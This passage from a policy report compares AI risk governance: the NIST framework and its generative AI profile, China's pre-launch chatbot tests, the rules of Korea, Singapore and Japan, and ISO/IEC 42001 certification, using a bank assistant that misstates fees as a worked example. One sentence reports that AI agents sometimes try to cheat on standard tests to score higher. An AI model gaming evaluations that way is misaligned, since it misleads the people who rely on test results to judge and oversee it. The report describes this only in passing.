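| Map | Describes the purpose, the users, the system's limits and the people it could harm | Enough knowledge of the setting for a first decision on whether to go ahead |
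| Measure | Chooses metrics and tests the system before launch and regularly in use | Documented, repeatable tests, and a list of the risks it could not measure |
| Manage | Ranks and treats the risks, and decides whether to proceed | Treatment plans, a record of residual risks, and a way to switch the system off |

Map, Measure and Manage roughly follow the ISO sequence from scope to treatment, while Govern runs alongside them. NIST says the actions are not a checklist and that users may take the functions in any order, though most would start with Govern and then Map. An organisation with few staff may choose only some of the categories.

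Some of the outcomes resemble the old bank guidance, SR 11-7. Under Measure, people who did not build the system should take part in regular assessments. They can be outside assessors or the organisation's own experts. Colleagues from another department would therefore qualify, even if they lacked the standing that SR 11-7 called for in validators.

Measure also covers seven characteristics of a trustworthy system: valid and reliable, safe, secure and resilient, accountable and transparent, explainable and interpretable, protective of privacy, and fair, with harmful bias managed. These characteristics can conflict. If the bank keeps every conversation in full, it can trace a wrong answer to its cause, but it also holds more of its customers' private information. NIST notes that analysis can reveal such a trade-off without showing how to resolve it, and asks organisations to resolve it openly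 and give their reasons.

### Why NIST sets no acceptable level of risk

The framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance", the amount of risk an organisation is ready to bear to achieve its objectives. NIST's main reason is that the right amount depends on the use. That amount also changes over time, and laws or industry rules may already set it. Where no such rules exist, the organisation should define a reasonable tolerance itself.

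A numerical limit also means little if two assessors would measure the same system differently, and NIST acknowledged in 2023 that experts did not agree on robust, verifiable ways to measure AI risk. A limit needs a baseline as well. If the bank's clerks misstate one fee in 200, an assistant that misstates one in 1,000 would be an improvement, but few organisations have measured their staff's errors in the same way.

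NIST says an organisation should safely cease development and deployment if severe harm is occurring, significant harm is imminent or catastrophic risks are present, until it can manage the risk. But the organisation itself decides whether any of these conditions applies.

### The generative AI profile

A profile applies the framework to a particular setting or technology. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), subtitled *Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile*, does this for systems that produce text, images and other content. NIST wrote it under an executive order from President Biden. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but NIST still publishes the profile.

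The profile describes twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse. NIST suggests one way to group them:

- **Failures of the technology:** confabulation (confident false statements); dangerous, violent or hateful content; harmful bias and overly uniform output; and badly vetted or untraceable components from suppliers.
- **Misuse and poor interaction with people:** help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; misleading content on a large scale; obscene or abusive material; and human habits such as relying too much on a system.
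- **Wider effects:** environmental damage and infringement of intellectual property.

Data privacy, the twelfth risk, belongs to all three groups.

The list of twelve risks is partly out of date. NIST included only risks for which it had evidence in mid-2024, and it cited research that found language models little better than a search engine for planning a biological attack. Models have become far more capable since then. The list also has no separate entry for an agent that takes a wrong action, such as making a mistaken payment, so an assessor who starts from the list has to add that risk.

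The profile then suggests a little over 200 actions, each with a code that links it to a subcategory of the framework. GV-1.3-002, for instance, is the second action under subcategory 1.3 of Govern. Each action is also tagged with the risks it addresses, so a company can look up the actions for a given risk. Only 49 of the 72 subcategories have actions. The working group that advised NIST had focused on governance, testing before deployment, incident disclosure, and tracing where content comes from. Many of the actions therefore deal with matters such as watermarks, which do little to help a bank ensure that a model states its fees correctly.

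### A wrong fee through the four functions

The profile uses the term "confabulation" for the bank assistant's most familiar fault, which is confidently stating false information. It tags eighteen actions with this risk: three under Govern, none under Map, ten under Measure and five under Manage.

Under Govern, action GV-1.3-002 is to set minimum performance thresholds and review them when deciding whether to launch. The bank's existing limit of five serious failures a month is a suitable threshold. Another action is to give users information about the system before they begin, especially where the risks are greater. The bank could tell customers that the assistant can be wrong and where to find the official fee list.

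Map has no action with the confabulation tag, so a bank that searched by tag alone would skip the function. Two relevant actions are tagged for information integrity instead: comparing the system's output with answers known to be true (MP-2.3-001), and using and documenting fact-checking techniques (MP-2.3-003). The bank can check answers about fees against its price list. Correct answers about refunds are harder to prepare, because whether the bank owes one may depend on details the customer has not mentioned. The bank should notice this difference during Map and perhaps decide to send refund questions to a clerk.

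Under Measure, MS-2.5-001 warns against drawing conclusions from narrow or anecdotal tests. For example, NIST notes that passing a professional licensing exam written for people does not guarantee that a model is reliable in that profession. A provider's announcement that its model passed a banking exam is therefore weak evidence that the model will state the bank's own fees correctly. MS-2.5-003 calls for verifying the sources that the system cites, since an assistant can support a wrong fee by citing a clause that does not exist. MS-4.2-002 calls for evaluating the system in real-world conditions, which may expose problems that controlled tests miss.

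Under Manage, the bank monitors the assistant after launch (MG-4.1-002) and records errors and near misses (MG-4.3-002), such as a wrong fee that a clerk corrects before the customer pays it. The bank also retrains or withdraws a model that performs outside the limits (MG-3.2-009). A bank that rents its model usually cannot retrain it, but it can narrow the assistant's task, change provider or switch the assistant off.

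Suppose staff read 2,000 of the month's 50,000 conversations and find one wrong fee. At that rate, there would be 25 a month, five times the limit. But the 95% confidence interval runs from about one to about 140 a month, so the bank cannot yet tell whether it has exceeded its limit. The profile contains no rule for this case, which leaves the bank to decide how many conversations to read and whether to suspend the assistant while it reads more.

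### New guidance on testing, monitoring and incidents

NIST's later documents address some of these gaps. In January 2026 its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which also tests developers' models under voluntary agreements, released a draft called NIST AI 800-2. It covers automated benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that a computer runs and marks. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft's three parts: setting objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. The intended readers include technical staff at deployers as well as developers. Comments on the draft closed on 31 March.

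For the bank, the first part may matter most. A public benchmark of general knowledge gives a convenient score but contains no questions about the bank's fees. NIST acknowledges that benchmarks cannot meet every objective of an evaluation, though they help organisations that are short of time, expertise or money. In a March overview of its AI programmes, NIST (2026) also reported CAISI's findings that AI agents sometimes try to cheat on standard tests to score higher, and that security benchmarks often overstate how robust models are against attackers who adapt.

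The same overview lists two companion publications that relate to the bank's two remaining difficulties with the wrong fee. AI 800-3 covers statistical models for evaluations, which bear on how much a sample of conversations can show. AI 800-4 covers how to monitor a system, such as the bank's assistant, after deployment.

A further draft, AI 200-2, sets out a four-stage method for designing an assessment around an organisation's own objectives, in place of a single test for everyone, according to the American National Standards Institute's notice *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). Comments closed on 6 October. In November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invited comments on a draft about "uplift", the extra ability that a system gives its users. The 2024 profile offered little guidance on measuring uplift.

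Guidance on incidents is at an earlier stage. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced internal report IR 8621 on 2 November. The report presents the findings of a May workshop with more than 400 participants. It covers attacks on AI systems as well as harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. NIST's plans include updating its guidelines on responding to cybersecurity incidents and clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users. Clearer responsibilities would help the bank. If the provider updates its model overnight and the assistant starts to misstate fees, the bank may see the errors first, while only the provider knows what changed.

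NIST is planning a profile for operators of critical infrastructure, such as power grids and water systems. So far it has issued only a concept note, dated 7 April 2026, according to its *AI Risk Management Framework* web page. The profile would point operators to specific practices for using AI, which could make it more concrete than the general framework.

### The unfinished revision

The framework itself has not changed since 2023. In its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change. NIST's March 2026 overview still listed the revised framework as future work. In August, a notice above the online *Executive Summary* (2023) described the revision as in progress, and no new version appears to have come out by early December. NIST had separately planned a formal review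 of the framework by 2028.

The clearest target in the 2023 text is a category under Govern that gives priority to workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility. It includes the advice that a team with varied backgrounds and expertise should inform decisions about risk. The generative AI profile could lose more text if NIST applies the instruction there too, because it discusses misinformation at length. The wrong fee would be unaffected. Tests for unequal treatment of customers could change, because NIST could read the instruction broadly even though it does not mention harmful bias.

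### "Super intelligence" as the official word for AI

Under a September 2026 order, federal agencies write "super intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence". By the end of that month NIST had retitled its main AI page "Super intelligence", but the framework kept its old name.

Researchers generally use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, but the official term has no such threshold. The OCC includes customer service among the uses of super intelligence that its examiners may review, so an assistant that only explains card fees counts as super intelligence. The order did not change the legal definitions of AI, so a statute that regulates "artificial intelligence" covers the same systems as before, and an agency's adoption of the other term does not change a company's duties.

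### How a voluntary text gains legal force

Nobody can fine a company for ignoring NIST's framework, but legislatures, customers and courts can give companies other reasons to follow it. The most direct of these is a safe harbour, a legal provision that protects an organisation from liability if it followed a named framework.

Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act took effect in January 2026. It prohibits certain intentional uses of AI, such as developing a system in order to discriminate unlawfully, and the state's attorney general enforces it. A company that discovers a violation through an internal review has a defence if it substantially complies with the latest version of NIST's generative AI profile or with another recognised framework.

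This defence applies only to claims under that act, so it would not help a bank accused under consumer law of misstating its fees. The defence follows the latest version of the profile, so if NIST removes a subject, a company in Texas may no longer need to address it to keep the defence.

Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, relied on NIST more heavily. It required deployers of high-risk systems to run a risk management programme, and named the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, as benchmarks for it. Following one of them could also support a defence. The 2024 text shows how a state can turn voluntary guidance into a legal test, but it is not a reliable guide to companies' current duties, because the legislature postponed the act in 2025 before it took effect.

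Contracts can make the framework binding without a statute. A public agency or a large company can require bidders to follow it, and a supplier that agrees but does not comply can be in breach of contract. The profile suggests terms for such contracts: quality and security standards, a right to evaluate the supplier's processes, clear liability for incidents and for changes to the system, and notice of serious incidents. The terms on changes and notice are especially valuable to the bank, which has to restart its tests with each new model. However, a large provider may refuse to negotiate with a small bank.

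Courts and regulators can also use a voluntary text as evidence of what a careful organisation would have done. The law firm Crowell & Moring says in *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* that another NIST document, a draft cybersecurity profile for AI, could become a de facto benchmark for regulators, federal agencies and plaintiffs. The same reasoning would apply to false statements. A customer's lawyer could ask why the bank never checked answers against its price list when a well-known federal document suggests doing so.

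### Whether an organisation can fail the framework

All these legal uses depend on being able to tell whether an organisation has followed the framework, and critics object, with good grounds in the text, that it is too general for that. Under one subcategory of Measure, an organisation is expected to demonstrate that its system is safe and that the residual risk does not exceed the organisation's own tolerance. A bank that tolerates 1,500 serious failures a month could support that claim with 100 clean tests, while a bank that tolerates five would need about 30,000. Both could document every step, and the framework contains no number that would show the first bank's limit to be unreasonable.

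The reply is that the limit has to depend on context. A wrong card fee costs a customer a few dollars, while a wrong drug dose can kill, so a single limit would be far too strict for one use or far too lax for the other. NIST also lacks the detailed industry knowledge of a bank supervisor or medical regulator, and in the framework it tells organisations to follow any limits such bodies set.

This is a good argument against a universal number, but it only partly answers the criticism. An outsider needs to see the bank's limit and test results to check whether the bank set the limit before testing, whether the tests could support it and whether the bank acted when it was exceeded. NIST asks the bank to document its tolerance but does not ask it to publish the figure. Where no regulator has set a limit, the bank can also choose a lenient one and meet it.

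It is also unclear how much the framework reduces harm. In 2023 NIST left evaluating the framework's effectiveness to future work and encouraged users to check periodically whether it had improved how they manage risk. A company that can show it followed the framework has evidence of an orderly process, which may be enough for a safe harbour, but a customer would still need the test results to know how often the assistant is wrong.

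## China's tests before release, and the rules of Korea, Singapore and Japan, 2023 to 2026

China sets a numerical limit on the tolerable failure rate for chatbots offered to the public, whereas NIST leaves that limit to each organisation. A Chinese national standard specifies how many questions a company should put to its model and what share of the answers must be acceptable. The authorities then test the model themselves before it launches. Korea, Singapore and Japan have also written rules or guidance for language models, but none of them requires companies to obtain such approval.

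### Which Chinese services need approval

The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) took effect on 15 August 2023. They cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. Tools that a company uses only internally are exempt, so the measures would cover the bank's website assistant but probably not a version that drafts replies for clerks. The provider is legally responsible for the output as its producer. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop the model from generating it, retrain the model and report the matter.

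Article 17 also requires a security assessment and a filing with the authorities for any service with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". The measures do not define the phrase, which comes from older internet rules. According to *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), an overview by lawyers at Han Kun, regulations on recommendation algorithms (2022) and synthetic media (2023) already required filings from such services.

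The practice has changed more than the wording. For *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, the pseudonymous researcher Bit Wise interviewed Chinese lawyers who had guided companies through the process in spring 2024. A company could launch a recommendation algorithm first and file within ten working days. For a public chatbot, it had to submit its self-assessment, user agreement, data annotation rules, blocked keywords and test questions, and then open test accounts for the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. If officials disliked the model's behaviour, the company adjusted it and the officials tested it again, sometimes for several rounds. Some lawyers said the regulator had outsourced the testing, and accounts differed on whether provincial offices ran tests or only forwarded documents to Beijing.

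Scholars have disagreed about whether this amounts to a licence. Angela Huyue Zhang relayed lawyers' reports that it was only a registration, while Matt Sheehan argued that regulators turned registration into licensing by withholding acceptance until the model satisfied them. For public chatbots, the interviews in Bit Wise support Sheehan, because the authorities had access before launch and could keep a model offline. But a company could not formally fail, and the government published only successful filings, so outsiders cannot calculate a rejection rate.

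An application that calls an already filed model through a programming interface can register with the local office, which is easier than filing. A company that fine-tunes a model or runs an open-source one itself generally needs the full filing, according to *What is China's AIGC Filing?* by the consultancy AppInChina. The bank could therefore avoid much of the work by calling a filed model.

The number of approvals has grown quickly. Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List* records 302 filed services at the end of 2024, and MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives 748 a year later. The Cyberspace Administration of China's latest notice, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), puts the total at 1,245 by 31 October 2026, plus 955 locally registered applications. The regulator accepted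 133 filings in September and October, more than two a day. In 2024, when the total was below 200, one lawyer told Bit Wise that officials were already struggling to keep up. The published figures do not show whether the regulator has since hired more testers or now tests each model less.

### From technical document to national standard

Companies at first worked from TC260-003, National Technical Committee 260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). The provider could assess itself or hire an outside firm. It marked each provision as met, not met or not applicable, attached evidence and submitted the report with its filing. If it assessed itself, the people responsible for the company, the safety assessment and the legal part of that assessment all had to sign the report. If a provider missed a requirement but explained why and described its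 plan to meet it, the overall conclusion was "partially met".

The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard numbered GB/T 45654-2025, has carried the same tests forward since 1 November 2025. GB/T marks a recommended standard, so companies have no general duty to follow it. But its introduction links it to filing and registration, and a company that needs approval has little reason to use a different test. Companies that must pass the test helped to draft the standard, including Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek, alongside universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

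The standard lists 31 risks in five groups. The provider must build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, with a minimum number for each risk.

| Group | Number of risks | Examples | Minimum questions for each risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | Subversion, separatism, harm to the national image, obscenity | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, sex, age, health | 50 |
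| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright infringement, disclosure of trade secrets | 20 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Privacy, reputation, physical or mental health | 20 |
| Failure to meet the needs of sensitive services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate or useless content in medicine or finance | 20 |

The minimums add up to 1,130 questions, of which 850 concern the first two groups. The provider chooses how to distribute questions beyond these minimums. It must update the bank at least once a month and keep a library of at least 10,000 keywords, which it updates weekly.

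Testing begins with the training data. Before collecting from a website or other source, the provider samples the content. If more than 5% is "illegal and unhealthy", which mainly means content in the first four groups of risks, the provider must not collect from that source. It samples again after collection and applies the same limit. Once it has filtered the data, people check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of each type, such as text or images, and at least 96% must be clean. Software checks at least 10% of the data, and at least 98% of that sample must be clean.

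Next, people judge the model's answers to at least 1,000 questions drawn at random from the bank, and software does the same for at least 1,000. In each check, at least 90% of the answers must be judged free of all 31 risks.

Two further tests measure refusals, each using a bank of at least 500 questions. The first bank contains questions the model must refuse, covering the 17 risks in the first two groups. The second contains questions it must not refuse, on subjects such as China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", as well as gender and health. The provider draws at least 300 questions from each bank. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first sample and no more than 5% of the second. Without the second test, a company could make its chatbot look safe by having it refuse anything sensitive.

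The 5% limit on sources and the 90% pass rate for answers are requirements in the main text. The refusal rates and the 96% and 98% marks for filtered data are in an appendix headed "for reference", although the main text does require the model to refuse extreme questions and answer all others.

### A chatbot that fails twice

Suppose a start-up in Hangzhou has trained a general text-only chatbot and runs the tests on two versions of it. The results in this example are invented.

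| Check | Pass mark | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 training items, checked by people | At least 96% clean | 3,880 (97%) | 3,880 (97%) |
| 10% of the training data, checked by software | At least 98% clean | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| 1,000 answers, judged by people | At least 90% acceptable | 930 (93%) | 915 (91.5%) |
| 1,000 answers, judged by software | At least 90% acceptable | 940 (94%) | 922 (92.2%) |
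| 300 questions it must refuse | At least 95% refused | 291 (97%) | **282 (94%)** |
| 300 questions it must answer | At most 5% refused | **27 (9%)** | 12 (4%) |

Version 1 fails because it refuses 27 questions that it should answer, when the limit is 15. The start-up retrains it to refuse less. Version 2 passes that test but answers 18 questions that it should refuse, three more than the standard allows. Under the standard's method, failing one test makes the whole assessment of the model's output "non-compliant". The start-up needs a third version that better distinguishes the two kinds of question, because making the model more or less cautious overall would just make it fail the other test.

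The tests would be different for the bank's assistant because it is a specialised model. The provider of such a model can leave irrelevant subjects out of the questions the model must answer, but should then include them in the questions it must refuse. An assistant for accounts and cards could therefore fail by answering an ordinary question about Chinese history.

### What a pass leaves unknown

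The questions target known risks, so the 90% pass mark does not mean that one in ten ordinary conversations may go wrong. A more serious weakness is that the mark applies to all the answers together. Suppose a bank of 2,000 questions contains the minimum of 20 on privacy and 20 on personal information. A random sample of 1,000 would include about 20 of those 40. An assistant that answered all of these unacceptably would lose only two percentage points, and would still pass if it would otherwise have scored at least 92%. A minimum score for each risk would prevent this, but the standard sets none.

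The provider also writes the questions and the rules for judging the answers. The standard suggests using a bank of risky questions to improve the model during training, and does not require the final test to use questions the model has never seen, so a high score may partly reflect training on the same questions. Monthly updates to the questions reduce this problem. The regulator's own trials through the test accounts are a better check, but officials do not publish the questions they ask.

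The output test covers the model's raw answers, before any filter changes them, so a company cannot hide a bad model behind a list of blocked words. The bank would therefore get no credit in this test for its most important safeguard, the software that limits searches to the logged-in customer's records. The standard has separate requirements for the surrounding system, including monitoring for injection attacks, backups and a new safety assessment after each important model update. An assessor mainly reviews records and checks that these measures exist, and the standard sets no pass mark for how well they work.

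The standard sets no separate pass mark for accuracy. Providers must use "technical measures" to reduce errors, but gross inaccuracy counts among the 31 risks only for sensitive services such as finance and medicine. Even then, the standard defines it as a serious conflict with common scientific knowledge or mainstream opinion. The bank's most familiar failure, a wrong fee for a cash withdrawal, conflicts with neither, so it might not count.

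The list also omits agents that take wrong actions. Under the 2024 document, providers were to pay attention to long-term risks, including AI that could deceive people or replicate itself, and to the use of models to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons. The document set no tests for these risks, and the 2025 standard omits the passage. The 2025 standard also drops the rule that a service built on another company's model must use a filed one, although the registration route still depends on filed models.

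The tests check political content closely. The first group of risks includes incitement to overthrow the socialist system and harm to the national image, alongside terrorism and pornography, which many other countries also restrict. A truthful answer about an official abuse could count as harming the national image, and the provider has to decide in advance how its testers will judge such cases. The limit on refusals gives little protection to candid answers, because a chatbot can pass both the refusal test and the content test by giving the official account of China's political system, while a critical answer could fail the content test.

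Desmarais (2026), in *China's AI chatbots censor politically sensitive questions, study finds*, reports a *PNAS Nexus* study which found that Chinese models refused political questions or answered them inaccurately more often than foreign models did. This is consistent with the incentive the tests create, but the comparison cannot separate the effect of the tests from that of training data, which other censorship has already shaped. The incentive is still clear, and it makes China's pass rate a poor measure of safety for anyone who does not share the government's view of what is harmful.

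### Enforcement in China

The Interim Measures create no fines of their own and refer to the penalties in China's cybersecurity, data and privacy laws. Where those laws are silent, regulators can issue a warning or order corrections, and they can suspend the service if the company refuses or the case is serious. They can also have a foreign service blocked.

Regulators have used some of these powers against companies that skipped the assessment. Two cases appear in Xinhua's *国家网信办发布近期网络安全等领域执法典型案例* (2026), a list of enforcement cases from 15 September. A company in Sichuan offered AI chat and image generation inside the messaging app WeChat without the required assessment or labels on the generated content, and regulators ordered the program offline. A company in Jiangsu ran two websites that passed users' questions on to several large models. Regulators warned it and ordered it to correct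 the problem and discipline those responsible. The list includes no fine for either company, though it includes fines for several companies with poor data security.

Supervision continues after approval. In early September the regulator told the operators of four leading chatbots, Doubao, Yuanbao, Qianwen and Wenxin Yiyan, to check their services and improve how they detect content harmful to minors, according to 羊城派's *网信办督促豆包、元宝、千问等大模型整改，AI乱象整治已清理违规信息561万余条* (2026). By then, officials and platforms had removed more than 5.61 million items in a wider campaign against misuse of AI. That figure doesn't measure how often approved models produce such material.

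On the four questions about authority, China therefore imposes a legal duty on services offered to the public, has officials check the providers' self-assessments, and has used its power to keep or take services offline. The main uncertainty is how good the official check is, because neither the tests nor the failures are public.

### Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It requires no approval before launch, and its heavier duties depend on how a system is used or how large a model is. "High-impact" uses include medical care, hiring, loan decisions, and parts of energy and transport. A company must consider beforehand whether its system belongs in this category, and can ask the Ministry of Science and ICT to confirm whether it does.

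For a high-impact system, the company must draw up and carry out a risk management plan, protect users, arrange human oversight and keep records of what it did. It must also be able to explain the system's results and main criteria as far as is technically feasible. Under the act, companies need only "endeavour" to assess the impact on people's fundamental rights. When government bodies buy AI, they should favour products that have undergone such an assessment, which gives suppliers a commercial reason to carry one out.

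If the bank used a language model to help decide who gets a loan, it would have all these duties. For the assistant that explains card fees, the bank would probably have only the transparency duties for generative AI, which are to tell customers beforehand that they are dealing with AI and to label the output.

The act has separate rules for the largest models, with a threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations in training. The implementing decree adds conditions on how advanced the model is and how widely it could affect people. A developer of such a model must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life, maintain a system for responding to safety incidents and submit the results to the ministry. The law has no equivalent of China's question bank or its 90% mark, so developers have more freedom to choose their tests and the ministry has less to compare them with.

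The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000. It applies to a company that fails to give the required notice about AI, to a large foreign company that does not appoint a representative in Korea, and to any company that defies a corrective order. A bank without a risk management plan would therefore normally be fined only if it ignored an order to correct this. The ministry has also promised a grace period of at least a year, so it does not plan to impose fines before 2027. During that period it will investigate only in exceptional cases, such as deaths or serious violations of rights. Korea has a binding duty and a public authority to check compliance, but the fine is small for a large company.

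### Singapore's guidance for applications and agents

Singapore relies on voluntary guidance, some of which addresses the bank's practical problem more closely than either law does. In May 2025 its Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) published a draft "starter kit" for testing finished applications built on language models, whereas China's output test examines the raw model. The draft covers four risks: false statements, undesirable content, disclosure of data and vulnerability to hostile prompts.

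The kit draws on a pilot in which Singapore paired 17 organisations that were deploying generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. One lesson was to test inside an application as well as at its output. If the bank's assistant states a wrong fee, the search component may have fetched an old price list, or the model may have misread the right one. These faults need different repairs, and the final answer alone does not show which one occurred. Organisations in the pilot seldom had suitable test data at the start. Another lesson was that a language model can help mark answers if people check its marking.

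In January 2026 IMDA added a framework for agents. It recommends that organisations first limit what an agent can do, through their choice of tasks, tools and permissions. People should approve important steps, such as payments or irreversible changes, and the organisation should check that they do not approve by habit. IMDA also recommends tests before launch, gradual release with monitoring, and training for users. The OCC later gave its bank examiners a similar framework, which also covers delegated powers and reversibility.

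Neither document creates a duty or a penalty, and no authority checks whether an organisation has followed it. The organisation remains responsible under ordinary law for what its agents do. A bank in Singapore also has a financial supervisor with its own powers, so IMDA's guidance may be most useful to the bank as a source of tests it can show that supervisor.

### Japan's reliance on cooperation

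Japan passed an AI law in May 2025, and it took full effect that September. Most of it concerns research, skills and national strategy, under a headquarters led by the prime minister. Companies that develop or use AI have a duty to cooperate with government measures, but the law does not require risk assessments or impose fines. The government can investigate cases where AI has harmed people's rights, and can respond with guidance, advice and information.

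The technical advice is in separate voluntary documents. Guidelines for business, which two ministries first issued in April 2024, divide responsibilities among developers, providers and business users. Japan's AI Safety Institute has published a guide on what to evaluate, from toxic output to privacy and robustness, and another on red-teaming. A company can choose the advice that suits its product, and no official has to approve the result.

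This approach depends on companies responding to requests. In an early case, in January 2026, Japan's Cabinet Office asked X, the social network that hosts the chatbot Grok, to improve its safeguards after users had made Grok produce sexualised images of real people. X restricted the feature that month. But authorities in Europe and elsewhere in Asia were also pressing the company, and some of them could fine it or block the service, so the change is weak evidence that a Japanese request would have been enough by itself.

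## ISO certification and the European standards written for the AI Act, 2023 to 2026

A company that sells one chatbot in China, Korea and Japan has to follow three sets of rules. International standards offer it one method that customers in all three countries recognise, and a certificate to show it uses that method. When the EU needed technical rules to support its AI Act, the European Commission examined the main international standard, found it unsuitable, and left European bodies to write their own.

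### How ISO and IEC make standards

ISO has one member for each country, usually the national standards body, such as DIN in Germany or SFS in Finland. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which covers electrical technology, has a similar structure, and the two run a joint committee on AI. National bodies send experts to draft a standard, then vote on the draft. It passes if two thirds of the participating members support it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. ISO aims for consensus, which it defines as no important group keeping up its opposition on a substantial point. Neither organisation can compel anyone to use the standards.

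By July 2026 the joint committee had published 44 standards and was working on 48 more, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from the Luxembourg government. Four of its standards deal directly with assessing and managing risk:

| Standard | Year | Purpose | Certification |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 23894 | 2023 | Guidance that adapts ISO 31000 to AI | None |
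| ISO/IEC 42001 | 2023 | Requirements for managing AI in an organisation | Available to any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | 2025 | Guidance on assessing an AI system's effects on people and society | None |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | 2025 | Requirements for the firms that certify others under 42001 | Accreditors use it to check those firms |

Whether an organisation can be certified against a standard depends largely on whether the standard sets requirements. Standards use "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, and an auditor can only fault an organisation for missing a requirement. ISO/IEC 23894 consists of recommendations. It keeps the steps of ISO 31000 and adds lists of typical AI objectives and sources of risk, such as the level of automation. A bank could use it to fill in its risk register, but an auditor could not certify that the bank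 had done so correctly.

### The steps of ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001 describes a management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines an organisation uses to set objectives for its AI and check whether it meets them. The bank and the provider of its model could each obtain a certificate for their own part of the work.

The bank first decides which of its activities the system covers, and senior management adopts an AI policy. The bank then sets its risk criteria and carries out a risk assessment, using a method that gives comparable results when repeated. It has to consider consequences for itself, individuals and society.

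Next comes the treatment plan. The bank chooses its safeguards, then compares them with a list of 38 controls in an annex to make sure it has not overlooked a necessary one. It may leave out controls that it does not need and add others. It records these choices in a "statement of applicability", with a reason for each. For the assistant that answers questions about fees, part of the statement might look like this:

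| Subject of the control | Applies? | The bank's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Event logs | Yes | Staff need the conversation to trace a wrong fee |
| A way for outsiders to report harm | Yes | Customers may notice errors before staff do |
| Suppliers | Yes | The bank rents the model and depends on the provider's updates |
| Preparation of training data | No | The bank neither trains nor fine-tunes the model |

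The statement is often more informative than the certificate because it shows outsiders which safeguards the company judged unnecessary. Companies rarely publish it in full, but a large customer can ask for it. Management must also approve the treatment plan and accept the residual risk.

A separate impact assessment covers what the system could do to individuals, groups and society, through its intended use or foreseeable misuse. The bank must consider the results in its risk assessment. ISO/IEC 42005 explains how to carry out an impact assessment: when to start, who should take part, which uses are sensitive enough to need closer examination, and how to document the system, its data, the people affected, and the likely benefits and harms. For the assistant, the bank might find that customers with poor eyesight or limited German rely on it most and are least able to check a fee against the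 price list, which a risk assessment based only on refunds could miss.

The remaining steps check whether the bank does what it has planned. Internal auditors, who must not audit their own work, examine the system at planned intervals, and senior management reviews the results. When something goes wrong, the bank must correct it, look for the cause and check that the correction worked. Suppose the bank's procedure is to suspend the assistant within a day if it discloses a customer's record, and the logs show that staff once took nine days. To satisfy the standard, the bank has to find out why nobody acted sooner and fix the cause, not just apologise to the customer. The cause might be that the only person with permission to switch off the assistant was on holiday.

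### From accreditation to certificate

ISO writes standards but does not issue certificates. A company hires a certification firm, whose auditors read the company's documents, then interview staff and examine records to see whether it follows its own procedures. They classify any failure to meet a requirement as major or minor. The company must correct a major failure before it gets the certificate, but needs only an acceptable plan for correcting a minor one. The certificate normally lasts three years, and the firm audits the company at least once a year during that time.

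The company pays the certifier, which gives the certifier a reason to be lenient. Accreditation is meant to counter this. An accreditation body, such as the ANSI National Accreditation Board in the United States or the United Kingdom Accreditation Service, examines the certifier's competence and impartiality and watches some of its audits. ISO/IEC 42006 adds rules specific to AI, including what auditors must know and how much time an audit needs. Accreditation bodies also review one another, so that companies abroad can rely on a certificate. A certifier can suspend or withdraw a certificate, and an accreditation body can do the same to the certifier's accreditation. Unaccredited firms can also sell certificates, so a customer should check that the certifier is accredited.

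Amazon Web Services announced a certificate in November 2024 for four services, including Bedrock, through which customers rent language models. Anthropic followed in January 2025, with a certificate from the American audit firm Schellman, and Microsoft obtained one for Microsoft 365 Copilot later that year. The first two certificates came before ISO/IEC 42006, the standard for certifiers' competence in AI, which appeared in final form in July 2025.

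A certificate is good evidence that the organisation has a process and followed it in the cases the auditors sampled. The bank can expect a certified provider to have someone responsible for incidents, a record of changes to its model and a routine for correcting faults. But the auditors do not measure how often the model makes false statements or how easily an attacker can manipulate it, and the standard has no maximum failure rate. A provider could obtain a certificate with a mediocre model if it had documented the weaknesses and its management had accepted them.

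The certificate also covers only the activities listed in its scope. Amazon's certificate covered four services, so it was not evidence about Amazon's other services. No provider's certificate covers the bank's own price list, search component or instructions to the model, which would cause many of the assistant's mistakes.

### Why the EU did not adopt the ISO standards

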